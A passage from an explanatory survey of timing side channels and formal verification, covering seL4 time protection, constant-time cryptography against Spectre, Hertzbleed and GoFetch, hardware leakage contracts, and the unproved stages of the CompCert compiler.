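| i.MX6, Arm (2011) | 2,100 | not reported | 12 |
| Exynos4412, Arm (2012) | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Random variation can make a channel with zero capacity appear to leak slightly. To allow for this, Cock and colleagues used each set of measurements to simulate 1,000 zero-capacity channels and took the highest apparent bandwidth among them as a threshold. Every result with colouring was above its threshold, so each chip still leaked.

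On the Exynos4412, part of the leak came from the TLB, which colouring does not divide. Flushing the TLB at every switch reduced the leak only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the researchers could not find the source of the rest. At that rate, a cooperating sender could in theory pass on a 1,024-bit key in a little over 40 seconds. On the Intel chip, the sender could slow down the kernel by pushing the kernel's code out of the cache.

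Instruction-based scheduling failed on the Exynos4412 because the processor delivered interrupts late. A turn of 100,000 instructions should have let the receiver touch exactly 10,000 cache lines, but the processor apparently waited for a pause in the stream of instructions before delivering the interrupt, and the sender could influence when that pause came by causing cache misses. On the AM3358, the cycle counter, which any program could read, seemed to miss a cycle whenever the branch predictor guessed wrong. This opened a new channel of 1,100 bits per second.

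The newer and more complex chips generally leaked more under both defences, and Cock and colleagues concluded that developers were having to catch up with processor manufacturers. Their method could miss leaks too small to distinguish from noise.

### Partition, flush and pad

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, proposed making the operating system responsible for preventing timing channels as a class, as it already is for protecting memory. They define time protection as a set of mechanisms that together stop one domain's activity from affecting another's speed. The kernel divides what hardware it can between domains, chiefly the large caches. Whenever it switches domains, it flushes everything else, then waits until a fixed time before letting the next domain run.

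Flushing takes longer when a sender has changed more data in the cache, because the cache must write changed data back to memory before discarding them. On an Arm board, this difference alone carried 1.4 bits per switch between programs. To hide it, the system must wait so that every switch takes as long as the worst case.

The kernel is another shared resource. Ge and colleagues gave two domains separate colours but a single kernel, and the sender either made one of three system calls or did nothing. The state of the cache showed the receiver which part of the kernel had run, leaking 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. They addressed this by giving each domain a copy of the kernel in its own colours. The copies still share about 9.5 KiB of data per core on x86, which the kernel loads into the cache at every switch between domains so that the data's cache state is always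 the same.

Interrupts needed a separate defense. A sender could set a timer to go off during the receiver's turn and convey 0.9 bits through the timing of the interrupt. The modified kernel assigns each interrupt to a domain and blocks it while other domains run.

Ge and colleagues tested this on an Intel Haswell processor and on a Sabre board with an Arm Cortex-A9 processor. The next table gives the leak per observation in millibits (thousandths of a bit). A result above the noise limit is evidence of a leak, unless it is below one millibit, which is too small for the method to resolve. The two branch buffers are parts of the branch predictor.

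| Channel | Intel, before | Intel, after | Noise limit | Arm, before | Arm, after | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 30.2 | 39.7 |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 | 600 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 62.2 | 73.5 |
| Branch history buffer | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
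| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 | – | – | – |

Only Intel's second-level (L2) cache still showed a definite leak. The Arm results are weaker evidence than they look, because several of the noise limits are high. Some of these tests could have missed a leak of about 36 millibits per observation, which is equivalent to the 12 bits per second that Cock and colleagues had measured on an i.MX6, a chip from the same family.

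Colouring also stopped an attack between cores. On the Haswell machine, a spy program on one core monitored the shared cache while GnuPG, a widely used encryption program, decrypted a file on another core. The spy program could detect a pattern in the cache that encoded the secret key. The pattern disappeared once the two programs had different colours.

The slowdown was modest. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds on either machine, or 0.3% of a ten-millisecond turn, whereas flushing all the caches took 271 microseconds on Intel and 414 on Arm. With half the cache and padded switches, standard benchmark programs ran on average 3.4% slower on Intel (11.1% at worst) and 1.1% slower on Arm (7.1% at worst). Messages between programs took 13% to 15% longer on the Arm board, even within a domain, but about as long as before on Intel.

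### Missing operations and new hardware

The remaining leak on Haswell arose because Intel's instruction set could flush all the caches at once but not the first-level caches alone. Ge and colleagues imitated a first-level flush by reading and jumping through enough memory to replace the caches' contents, but this relied on undocumented behaviour. Intel had recently added an instruction to flush the first-level data cache, but it was not yet available on their machine, and Intel offered no equivalent for the instruction cache.

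Ge and colleagues had no way to reset the prefetchers, the circuits that predict which data or instructions a program will need next and load them in advance. Turning off the data prefetcher cut the L2 leak from 50.5 to 6.4 millibits. They suspected that the remaining leak came from the instruction prefetcher, which cannot be turned off. In earlier work, they had found that newer Arm cores also held state that no available instruction could clear.

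In the 2026 extended abstract *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Rob Sison, who works on the verification, reports that the x86 and Arm platforms the group evaluated all lacked a way to flush much of the state inside the core. None could wait in hardware until a set time, although waiting in software had worked well enough in measurements.

The group then turned to RISC-V, an open instruction set with processor designs that researchers can modify. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), by Nils Wistoff and colleagues, argues that dividing up the state inside a core requires hardware support that current instruction sets lack. The paper proposes a new instruction, fence.t, which resets all the hidden state in the core to fixed values and takes at least a specified time to finish. According to Buckley and colleagues, it closed every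 known timing channel on the open-source core where Wistoff's team built it. Adding fence.t required 0.4% more silicon, and running it took no longer than flushing the first-level data cache.

Cheshire, a RISC-V platform based on the same core, also has a last-level cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush one part at a time. Colouring, by contrast, allows only equal parts in fixed positions. But Cheshire is a research platform, and its features do not help on the x86 and Arm processors that seL4 already runs on.

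### Proving that time protection works

seL4's developers once considered it infeasible to prove the absence of timing channels. By November 2018 three of them had won a three-year grant to verify time protection, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection*, the project page of the group behind it at UNSW Sydney. Their idea was that if domains never share hardware state, a proof about timing becomes a proof about storage, which they already knew how to do.

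Nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly which memory accesses a processor makes, or in what order. For the storage theorem, seL4's developers had removed every observable choice from the specification, but they can't remove choices that the hardware makes. Buckley and colleagues therefore replace the exact sequence of accesses with a set of touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might use on a domain's behalf. If the set is {1, 2}, the processor might read 1 and then write 2, or do the reverse, or repeat either any number of times. The proof has to hold for every such sequence. The set can be much larger than necessary, as long as it stays within the running domain's memory.

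The model divides the hidden state into state that the kernel can flush, state that it can partition, and the clock. A domain may leave traces of its secrets in the flushable state, which the kernel flushes before another domain runs, or in its own partition, which other domains cannot observe. Secrets can also affect how long a switch between domains takes, and padding removes that effect by making the switch end at a fixed time. The model omits the receiver because it is enough to show that the hidden state the receiver can observe during its turn contains no secrets.

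The theorem, which Buckley and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL, is conditional. It applies to any system that meets three requirements:

- The system satisfies a slightly stronger version of seL4's existing confidentiality property, in which the set of touched addresses must not depend on secrets either.
- Every operation touches only addresses that belong to the running domain.
- The system carries out the switch between domains correctly.

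A system that meets the requirements stays confidential when the model includes caches, other hidden state and the clock. seL4 has not yet been proved to meet them.

That proof was unfinished in September 2026, when *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) reported on its progress. The original plan was for the specification to record which addresses had been touched. Many of seL4's existing proofs rely on certain operations, such as reading memory, changing nothing, but under this plan those operations changed the record. Following the plan meant altering the specification in more than 125 places, and over 685 breakages remained in the proofs even after the team had repaired others.

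The team now uses a fixed set of addresses for each domain and aims to prove that the kernel's references to objects never lead outside that set. It has connected the rest of the abstract specification to the 2023 theorem, but is still proving this property and extending the result to the C code. As of late 2026, no one has proved that seL4's implementation is free of timing channels, even on hardware with all the necessary features.

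The planned proof also covers only domains that do not communicate. Many secure systems need a one-way link, which lets a less secret domain send data to a more secret one without learning anything in return. Shared memory makes this hard because the more secret domain affects the cache merely by reading the data, and the sender can later detect the change.

Sison describes three ways to close this backward channel on existing hardware, and Varun Sethu evaluated them in a 2025 thesis. The kernel can copy the data between separate buffers during the switch, which closed the channel in tests but added 19% to 34% overhead per page. It can instead reserve colours for shared memory, but a typical Arm board has only 16, and the kernel still has to clear the shared data's traces from the cache. The third method, prefetching, is meant to clear those traces by loading chosen data in a fixed order.

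Verifying prefetching turned out to be infeasible. When a cache set is full, the processor uses a replacement policy that manufacturers seldom disclose to choose which line to discard. Whether loading one block removes another depends on that policy, so a proof would need an accurate model of it for every cache. Sison argues that asking manufacturers for such a model would be more intrusive than asking them for a flush instruction. In Sethu's tests, prefetching also failed to prevent leaks whenever the shared buffer had more lines than a cache set, because the processor discarded lines more or less at random. The team has since moved to Cheshire's divisible cache. In September 2026 they were still adding the padding that its flush operation needs, and had yet to verify the new communication mechanisms.

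### What the new theorem assumes about hardware

Buckley and colleagues set out what the processor must do as a contract between hardware and software. A flush must reset all the state inside the core to fixed values, and the time it takes may depend only on that state. The time the shared cache takes to supply an address may depend only on addresses that compete for the same space, and the time to flush an address from that cache may depend only on addresses of the same colour. Every flush, and any system call or interrupt that arrives just before the end of a turn, must have a known worst-case duration. Otherwise nobody could choose a safe length for the padding.

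A broader condition is that the processor's choice of memory accesses may depend only on hidden state that the model treats as visible to the running domain. A prefetcher that kept some record of the previous domain's accesses through a flush would violate this condition. Ge and colleagues traced a leak on Haswell to such leftover state. The new theorem would replace the admittedly false assumption that timing doesn't matter with specific requirements that a chip designer can try to meet, but someone still has to show that a given chip meets them. Wistoff's tests of fence.t are evidence that one processor does, though tests can't rule out every violation.

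The proof also assumes a single core with no hyperthreading, which lets two programs run on one core at the same time. Flushing between turns cannot separate programs that run simultaneously, and mainstream processors offer no adequate way to divide the connections between cores. Buckley and colleagues also exclude channels through memory controllers, power consumption, temperature and electromagnetic emissions.

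Time protection also cannot help a program that takes longer to process some secrets than others and then replies to an outsider who can time the reply. Buckley and colleagues regard such leaks as the program's responsibility, because they come from its algorithm and not from hardware that the operating system controls.

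## Timing and speculative-execution leaks in verified cryptography

Cryptographic programmers deal with such leaks by writing constant-time code, whose branches, memory addresses and variable-time operations do not depend on secrets. Some libraries, such as HACL* and EverCrypt, have machine-checked proofs of this property. The proofs rely on a leakage model, a formal list of what an attacker is assumed to observe while a program runs. Since 2018, researchers have found several ways that real processors leak more than the usual model includes. The attacks below are all research demonstrations, and most targeted libraries that followed the constant-time rules but had no proof of it.

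### What constant-time means

The usual leakage model records which way each branch goes, the address of each memory access, and the operands of any instruction whose duration depends on them. Write Obs(P, p, s) for the sequence of these observations when program P runs on public input p and secret s. P is constant-time if, for every p and every pair of secrets s and s′,

Obs(P, p, s) = Obs(P, p, s′).

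The running time of constant-time code may vary with public inputs, such as message length. The earlier PIN checker is not constant-time, because the number of comparisons it makes depends on the stored PIN.

Many ciphers replace one value with another from a table. Suppose a table T has four entries, at addresses 100 to 103, and a program computes y ← T[s] for a secret s. The program reads address 100 if s is 0 and address 103 if s is 3. Because the address depends on the secret, the program is not constant-time. On a processor with a data cache, an attacker may be able to tell which part of the table the program read.

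*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes CT-Verif, a tool that checks for such leaks by joining two copies of a program. It gives the copies the same public inputs but different secrets, then tries to prove that they always produce the same observations. Another method labels each value as public or secret, and anything computed from a secret value is also labelled secret. It rejects the program if a secret value is used as an address or a branch condition, as s is here. Labelling is simpler, but it can reject safe programs.

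To repair the lookup, the program reads the whole table and keeps only the entry it needs:

y ← 0
for i from 0 to 3:
m ← all ones if i = s, otherwise all zeros
y ← y OR (T[i] AND m)

The program must compute the mask m by arithmetic, without a branch. It then reads addresses 100, 101, 102 and 103 in that order for every value of s, so the observations are always the same and the checker accepts it. The repair makes the program slower, since a lookup in a 256-entry table now takes 256 reads instead of one. A compiler can also undo the repair by turning the mask back into a branch.

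The model is stricter than many processors require. For example, if a cache stores memory in blocks of 32 bytes, an attacker who sees only which block a program used cannot learn the lowest five bits of the address. A proof that a program hides the whole address holds for caches with any block size.

The model can be too lenient about arithmetic, though. *Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) points out that HACL* assumes integer multiplication always takes the same time, which is false on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors. A program verified under that assumption could leak on those machines even without any exotic hardware feature.

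### How Spectre defeats constant-time code

Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues (2019), in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, explain the problem with a short program that checks an index before using it:

if i < 4:
x ← A[i]
y ← B[x]

Suppose the public array A occupies addresses 40 to 43, the public array B occupies 44 to 47, and a secret key occupies 48 to 51. An attacker supplies the index 9. If the program executes as written, the check fails and neither read takes place. No secret influences a branch or an address, so the program is constant-time.

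In a Spectre attack, though, the processor wrongly predicts that the index is valid and runs ahead on that prediction. The attacker may have trained the branch predictor to make this mistake. The processor reads address 40 + 9 = 49, which holds part of the key, and puts the value in x. It then reads address 44 + x, and the data from that address stay in the cache after the processor has discarded x and y. The attacker can time its own memory accesses to work out which address the processor read, and therefore the value of x.

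The attack can also work without reading beyond the end of an array. In *Spectre Declassified*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Barnes and colleagues attacked code written in FaCT, a language that compiles to constant-time code. FaCT's type system labels values as public or secret, and a programmer can "declassify" a secret value once it is safe to reveal, such as an encrypted message. In one example, a loop encrypts a message bit by bit, and the program then declassifies the result and uses it as a table index. If the processor wrongly predicts that the loop ends immediately, it uses the unencrypted message as the index.

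They used this type of leak to recover the key from an AES implementation written in FaCT. The attack still worked after they compiled the program with speculative load hardening, a defence that masks values read on a mispredicted path to keep out-of-bounds data from leaking. They also demonstrated attacks on two AES implementations from OpenSSL. In their setup, the attacker's code called the cipher as a library and did not read its secrets directly. A real system would have to prevent such direct reads by other means.

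The FaCT attack is the closest of these demonstrations to an attack on verified cryptography. FaCT's formal guarantees covered only programs without declassification, run without speculative execution. The attack relied on both declassification and speculative execution, so it did not contradict any theorem.

Cauligi and colleagues also built Pitchfork, a tool that analyzes code for speculative leaks. It found some in three widely used cryptographic libraries, libsodium, OpenSSL and curve25519-donna, though finding a leak by analysis does not show that an attacker can use it to steal a key. OpenSSL's developers had by then changed their security model to exclude "physical system side channels".

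### Proofs that allow for wrong guesses

One response is to put the wrong guesses into the model. In the definition of speculative constant-time, a program runs on a list d of predictions that the attacker chooses, as well as on public and secret inputs. The program is secure if, for every p, s, s′ and d,

Obs(P, p, s, d) = Obs(P, p, s′, d).

The program with the bounds check fails this test. If d makes the processor continue past the check, the last observation is a read of address 44 + x, and that address differs between keys. The definition doesn't describe any particular branch predictor, so a proof holds for every branch predictor.

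The simplest repair is to put a fence, an instruction that stops speculation, after every branch, but this makes programs much slower. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues proposed a faster method, selective speculative load hardening, in which the program calculates a flag that shows whether the processor has taken a wrong path. In the example, the flag is set if i is 4 or more, and the program then replaces x with 0 before using it as an address. This works because the processor computes the flag by ordinary arithmetic instead of predicting it. Only values that the program treats as public need this masking, because the program never uses the others as addresses or branch conditions. In a preliminary count on cryptographic routines, this restriction reduced the number of masked reads by 80% or more.

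Jasmin, a programming language for fast cryptography, has a type system that enforces speculative constant-time. *Typing High-Speed Cryptography against Spectre v1* reports that protection against the basic form of Spectre slowed Kyber, a key-exchange scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, by less than 1%. In *Protecting Cryptographic Code Against Spectre-RSB*, Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) extended the protection to all known classes of Spectre attack. The slowdown rose to 5–7% for Kyber but stayed below 2% for most other algorithms. The team also used the Coq proof assistant to prove that the type system is sound and that the compiler's protective transformation preserves speculative constant-time. For FaCT, a simpler combination of hardening and fences caused a slowdown of under 10%.

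Existing constant-time checkers can do much of the checking for Spectre leaks if the program is first rewritten in *speculation-passing style*. Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *(Dis)Proving Spectre Security with Speculation-Passing Style*. It turns the list of predictions into an ordinary input and rewrites each branch to follow it. They proved that the original program is speculative constant-time exactly when the rewritten one is constant-time in the old sense. They used the method to verify part of an encryption scheme from TLS 1.2 that is secure only if the attacker sees which cache block a program uses but not the exact address. They also adapted it to a variant of Spectre in which the processor wrongly guesses whether a read depends on an earlier write.

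Libraries written in other languages need a different solution. *Serberus* (Mosier, Nemati and colleagues, 2023) presents compiler protections for constant-time code on existing processors and evaluates them on OpenSSL, libsodium and HACL*. It identifies two code patterns that the constant-time rules allow but that are unsafe on a speculating processor. A library such as HACL* can therefore have a valid proof under the older definition and still need this hardening.

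Speculative constant-time also relies on an assumption about hardware. Cauligi and colleagues said their definition works for any branch predictor and any cache-management policy that do not leak secrets directly, and they believed all practical hardware met this condition. But processors had other features whose behavior depended on the data itself.

### Hertzbleed

Modern processors adjust their clock frequency to stay within power and temperature limits. Power consumption depends slightly on the data, because handling ones takes a different amount of energy from handling zeros, and the energy needed to change one value into another depends on the values. *Hertzbleed* (Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues) showed that frequency therefore depends on the data too. An Intel i7-9700 running the same instructions throughout alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz, and it spent more time at the lower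 frequency when the data contained more ones.

A constant-time program may take the same number of clock cycles for every secret, but each cycle is shorter when the processor runs at a higher frequency. If the frequency varies with the secret, an outsider can detect the difference in running time with an ordinary clock, without measuring power.

The effect is usually too small to reveal individual secrets. Wang and colleagues found a way to amplify it in SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that was then a candidate for resisting attacks by quantum computers. A specially chosen message made the calculation produce zeros if two neighbouring bits of the secret key differed. Almost all the remaining values were then zeros too, so the processor used less power and ran faster.

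The Hertzbleed attack targeted two libraries over a network, Cloudflare's CIRCL and Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH. The paper describes both as constant-time implementations, not as formally verified ones. The attacker needed only to send requests and measure how long the server took to reply. For each key bit, the attacker sent 300 requests at once to CIRCL, or 1,000 to PQCrypto-SIDH, and repeated this 400 times, for a total of 120,000 or 400,000 requests. A batch of CIRCL requests took about 660 milliseconds if the key bit differed from the one before it, and about two milliseconds longer if they were the same. The unoptimized attack recovered the full key from CIRCL in 36 hours and from PQCrypto-SIDH in 89 hours.

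The attack did not contradict SIKE's mathematical security proof. The algorithm checks for malformed messages and would have rejected every message the attacker sent. But it ran this check at the end, after the duration of the calculation had already leaked information about the secret key.

Hertzbleed affected Intel Core processors from the 8th to the 11th generation, and researchers found the same vulnerability on AMD's Ryzen processors. Cloudflare and Microsoft responded by checking messages before the vulnerable calculation in SIKE. This slowed the operation by 5% in Cloudflare's CIRCL and 11% in Microsoft's PQCrypto-SIDH, and it stops only this attack on SIKE. According to the Hertzbleed website, SIKE has since been deprecated because of unrelated security concerns. Turning off the features that raise the processor's frequency prevents the leak more generally in standard configurations,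 but it makes the processor much slower.

This leak is hard to add to the constant-time model because if every operand influenced what an attacker could observe, no program could compute directly on a secret and pass the check. One alternative is masking, which splits a secret into random parts so that no single value depends on the secret. Wang and colleagues note that masked programs can still leak through power consumption in practice. There is formal work on power leaks, and Reineke cites a proof that Ibex, a small open-source processor core, satisfies a contract that covers them.

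### GoFetch

A conventional prefetcher bases its predictions on the addresses a program has used. Apple's M-series processors also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher (DMP), which uses the contents of memory. If a value in memory resembles an address, the DMP may load the data at that address into the cache. The constant-time rules allow a program to store a secret as long as the program never uses it as an address, but the DMP can still use the stored secret as one.

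An earlier study, *Augury*, discovered this prefetcher but reported that it responded only to a pattern of memory accesses that is rare in cryptographic code. *GoFetch* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) found that a single read was enough to activate it.

Real keys seldom look like addresses, so the attacker has to choose inputs that combine with the key to produce a value that does. Suppose a program stores s XOR x, where s is a secret and x is an input. The attacker can choose x so that the result resembles an address only if a particular guess about s is correct, then check the cache to see whether the DMP loaded that address. With RSA decryption in the Go programming language's library, the attacker could learn whether a chosen number was smaller than one of the two secret primes. Repeating this revealed the top 560 bits of the prime, from which a known mathematical method recovers the rest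 of the key.

Chen and colleagues recovered keys from four programs on an Apple M1. The times below are averages of three runs, and the Dilithium times exclude collecting signatures beforehand. The offline work does not need access to the victim's machine.

| Program attacked | Time on the victim's machine | Offline work |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 decryption, Go | 49 minutes | almost none |
| Diffie-Hellman key exchange (2,048 bits), OpenSSL | 2.3 hours | almost none |
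| Kyber-512, reference implementation | 59 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Dilithium-2 signatures, CIRCL | 9.9 hours | 4.6 hours |

For the first three targets, the attacker took 32 cache measurements for each guess or chosen message. The attacker had to run a program, without special privileges, on the same machine as the victim and be able to make the victim use its key. The two programs did not share memory. Chen and colleagues describe all four targets as constant-time but do not present any of them as formally verified. A proof under the usual leakage model would not have stopped the attack, because in that model the attacker cannot see the contents of memory.

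OpenSSL replied that attacks from the same machine were outside its threat model, and the Go team rated the problem as low severity. The developers of Kyber and Dilithium agreed that running the code on the M1's efficiency cores, which have no DMP, could be a short-term solution, and that the hardware would need fixing in the long term. The M1 has a setting that turns off the DMP, but according to the attack's website, GoFetch, using it requires operating system support, which macOS lacked at the time. Chen and colleagues also found a similar prefetcher in Intel's Raptor Lake processors, though it activates under narrower conditions.

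### Processor modes for data-independent timing

Arm, Intel and the developers of RISC-V have written some of the constant-time assumptions into their instruction sets. According to *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023), Arm's Data Independent Timing (DIT), a setting that any program can turn on, guarantees that certain arithmetic instructions take the same time for all operands. It also guarantees that the time of a memory access doesn't depend on the value read or written, though it may still depend on the address. The paper also describes odd gaps in the guarantees. For example, Arm's manual says that an instruction's timing must not depend on the registers it uses, but does not say the same about other registers.

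Intel's equivalent of Arm's DIT, Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT), explicitly covers data-dependent prefetchers, but only the kernel can turn it on. *SplittingSecrets* (2026), which proposes a compiler-based defence against these prefetchers, reports that its authors know of no operating system that lets ordinary programs request DOIT. Arm doesn't specify whether DIT covers them. It affects the prefetcher on Apple's M3 but not on the M1 or M2, so a program that sets DIT correctly can still be open to GoFetch on those older chips.

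A processor that supports RISC-V's Zkt extension must always execute the listed instructions in constant time, so there is no setting to turn on. But none of these guarantees rules out timing differences caused by speculation. Reineke considers it an open research question how to state the guarantees exactly, in a form that programmers could use in a proof.

### Contracts that a processor can satisfy or violate

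Proving a program constant-time is useful only if the processor reveals no more than the proof's leakage model lists. With a hardware-software leakage contract, researchers can test or prove whether a processor meets this condition. The contract lists what each instruction may reveal, in terms programmers can reason about without knowing the processor's internal design.

In Reineke's definition, σ and σ′ are two states of a processor that differ only in what programs can read directly, such as registers and memory. Contract(σ) is the sequence of observations that the contract lists for an execution starting from σ, and Attacker(σ) is what the attacker actually sees. The processor satisfies the contract if, for all such σ and σ′,

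Contract(σ) = Contract(σ′) implies Attacker(σ) = Attacker(σ′).

Reineke gives the example of a simple processor that takes one cycle for a division if the divisor is 0 or 1, and 32 cycles otherwise. This processor violates a contract in which division reveals only the number being divided, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 give the same observation under that contract but take different times. It satisfies a contract in which division reveals the divisor instead. A more precise contract would reveal only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, which would allow programmers to use secret divisors that are always larger than 1.

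One can prove that if a program's contract observations do not depend on secrets, and the processor satisfies the contract, the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. Programmers can therefore prove the first condition while chip designers separately prove the second. The ordinary constant-time rules amount to such a contract, and Spectre showed that modern processors violate it.

Researchers have proved that several small open-source RISC-V cores satisfy contracts of this kind, including DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex. *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025) derives the contract from the design. It alternates between proposing a contract and searching for leaks the contract misses, then proves that none remain. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) instead uses testing to find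 violations before the chip is manufactured. *A Scalable Formal Verification Methodology for Data-Oblivious Hardware* (2023) reports that, even in designs meant to have data-independent timing, some instructions had unexpected timing violations, though most of those it checked behaved as expected.

None of this is a proof for the processors in ordinary computers and phones. Their designs are secret, and Reineke says current methods could not handle such complex cores anyway. Outsiders can only test finished chips. They run a program on two inputs that should look identical under the contract, and check whether the hardware behaves differently. Such tests have uncovered several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors, and a vulnerability in Arm's Cortex-A53.

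### Proofs that reach the circuit

Another approach is to prove a program and a processor secure together. Parfait and an earlier system, Notary, did this for particular programs on particular processors, with proofs of functional correctness and confidentiality. Lau and colleagues argue that these methods do not show how to verify software and hardware components separately and then reuse them.

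The developers of the Granite method designed a four-stage processor that runs a subset of the RISC-V instructions, predicts branches and handles interrupts. They proved in the Rocq proof assistant that the processor's timing in every clock cycle depends only on public data and on what the contract lists.

The specification had to leave room for design choices, such as whether a processor takes an interrupt immediately or a few instructions later. A processor that took the interrupt immediately only when a secret bit was set would satisfy an ordinary specification but still reveal the bit, just as a scheduler whose decisions depended on secrets would in seL4. Granite therefore requires that such choices depend only on public information.

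Lau and colleagues then wrote a program that checks whether RISC-V code is constant-time, and proved the checker correct. They applied it to the Salsa20 cipher, compiled with a standard compiler. Combining this result with the processor proof gives one theorem about the compiled cipher running on the circuit, so nobody has to trust the compiler or the contract between software and hardware.

The proof also exposed a mistake in the contract. Lau and colleagues started with the familiar constant-time rules, adding only that the processor could reveal whether a multiplication operand was zero. They could not complete the proof until they also allowed the processor to reveal writes to the registers that control interrupts. One of these registers holds the address the processor jumps to when an interrupt arrives, so a secret stored there would affect which code runs next. Earlier work that verified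 constant-time programs down to RISC-V instructions had missed this leak.

CHERI hardware attaches bounds and permissions to each pointer. *SCHERI* (2026) models a CHERI processor that speculates, running instructions before it knows which way a branch will go. It proves that if two runs have the same public data and the same leakage at the instruction level, they also have the same leakage at the hardware level.

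### Do better models only invite new leaks?

After Spectre, Murray and van Oorschot warned that another exotic processor feature might need modelling the following year. Hertzbleed and GoFetch have largely proved them right. Each time, programmers who had followed the rules for constant-time code found that the rules rested on a false assumption about the hardware. The leaks came from speculation, variable frequency and prefetching, which designers had introduced to make processors faster or more efficient. These leaks would have existed without any proofs or improved models.

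There is also good evidence that each extension blocks some attacks. None of the three attacks depends on a secret-dependent branch or address in the program's normal execution, which the original constant-time rules forbid. Programs that don't follow those rules would still be open to the older attacks. Speculative constant-time rules out another broad class of attacks because it assumes the attacker can choose every branch prediction. A manufacturer can therefore change the branch predictor without requiring a new proof about the program. Lau and colleagues added branch prediction to their processor in less than a day, without having to change the specification.

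These gains may not be permanent, because they depend on the processor. Multiplication may take constant time on one chip but not on the next, and a manufacturer may add an optimisation that makes existing programs leak secrets without violating the published instruction set. A leakage contract would rule out such a change only if the manufacturer commits to it and someone checks that the chip satisfies it.

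Even Granite would not necessarily exclude the two newer leaks. Its theorem covers what happens in each clock cycle, but not power consumption or timing within a cycle. If a chip built from the design varied its frequency with its power consumption, a program could take the same number of cycles for every secret and still run for different lengths of time, as in Hertzbleed. A prefetcher like Apple's would violate Granite's requirement that memory access time not depend on stored values. The proof assumes that this requirement is met, and Lau and colleagues did not verify the memory system, where such a prefetcher would sit.

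## What verified compilers do not cover

Lau and colleagues checked the compiled instructions, so they did not have to trust a compiler. Most other software proofs are about source code, which a compiler then translates into machine instructions. If the compiler makes a mistake, those instructions may not have the properties that were proved. A verified compiler comes with a proof that its translation is correct, but parts of the compiler remain unproved, and the usual theorem does not rule out timing leaks that the compiler adds. The cases below are all bug reports, tests or demonstrations by researchers and developers.

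### CompCert's theorem

CompCert, the verified compiler that Pesin and colleagues extended with fault checks, handles most of the C language. Its developers wrote and verified most of it in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes how TELEPERM XS, a control platform for nuclear safety systems, uses CompCert to produce code for Arm processors.

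The theorem compares the behaviours of two programs. Blazy (2019), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, defines a behaviour as the sequence of a program's input and output operations, together with whether the program terminates, runs forever or "goes wrong" by doing something undefined. Write Beh(S) for the behaviours that CompCert's formal definition of C allows the source program S, and Beh(T) for those of the compiled program T. If CompCert turns S into T without reporting an error, and no behaviour of S goes wrong, then

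Beh(T) ⊆ Beh(S).

This is refinement again, with the source program as the specification. The compiled program may have fewer behaviours because C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order of evaluation within an expression.

The condition that the source program does not go wrong matters most for security. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, including using a null pointer. Reading or writing beyond the end of an array is also undefined, and attackers often exploit it. If an input makes the source program overrun an array, the theorem does not cover what the compiled program does next. Someone has to show separately that the source never does this, as seL4's developers did for their kernel.

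Even with these limits, the proof was large. Of the 42,000 lines of Coq in the original development, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages involved and 32,000 are the correctness proof (Donaldson, 2026).

### The unproved stages

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined everything that has to work for CompCert's guarantee to hold. A program passes through these stages in order:

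| Stage | Proof |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing and splitting the text into symbols | None |
| Parsing | The parser follows its grammar, but relies on an unproved "pre-parser" |
| Elaboration, which simplifies the parsed program and adds types | None |
| Type checking | Yes |
| Translation and optimisation, down to abstract assembly instructions | Yes |
| Expansion of pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory" | None |
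| Printing the instructions as assembly text | None |
| Assembly and linking, by another toolchain such as GCC | None, though a commercial tool checks the result on some processors |

The proved stages in the middle include all the optimisations. Some of the algorithms these stages use, such as the one that assigns variables to registers, are unproved, but the proof doesn't assume that their results are correct.

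The guarantee also depends on the formal definitions of C and of each processor's instructions. One assumption is that a request for memory always succeeds. An optimisation proved correct under this assumption could in theory delete a program's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

CompCert's theorem covers only programs that it compiled in full, but most programs also call libraries that other compilers produced. For example, a library may pass a 32-bit number in a 64-bit register and leave arbitrary bits in the upper half. If the CompCert-compiled code assumes that the upper half is zero, it may compute a wrong result. CompCert's developers try to follow each platform's conventions, but nobody has formalised those conventions for the proof.

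Users can avoid some of the unproved code. CompCert has optional extensions that its proof does not cover, and the developers of TELEPERM XS strictly avoid them.

### The Csmith experiment

The best evidence that the proof prevents bugs comes from a large testing project. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs. Each program does calculations and prints a checksum of its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the checksums. Csmith avoids undefined behaviour and the choices that C leaves unspecified, but its programs can still depend on platform details such as the width of integers. If the compilers agree on those details and the checksums still differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

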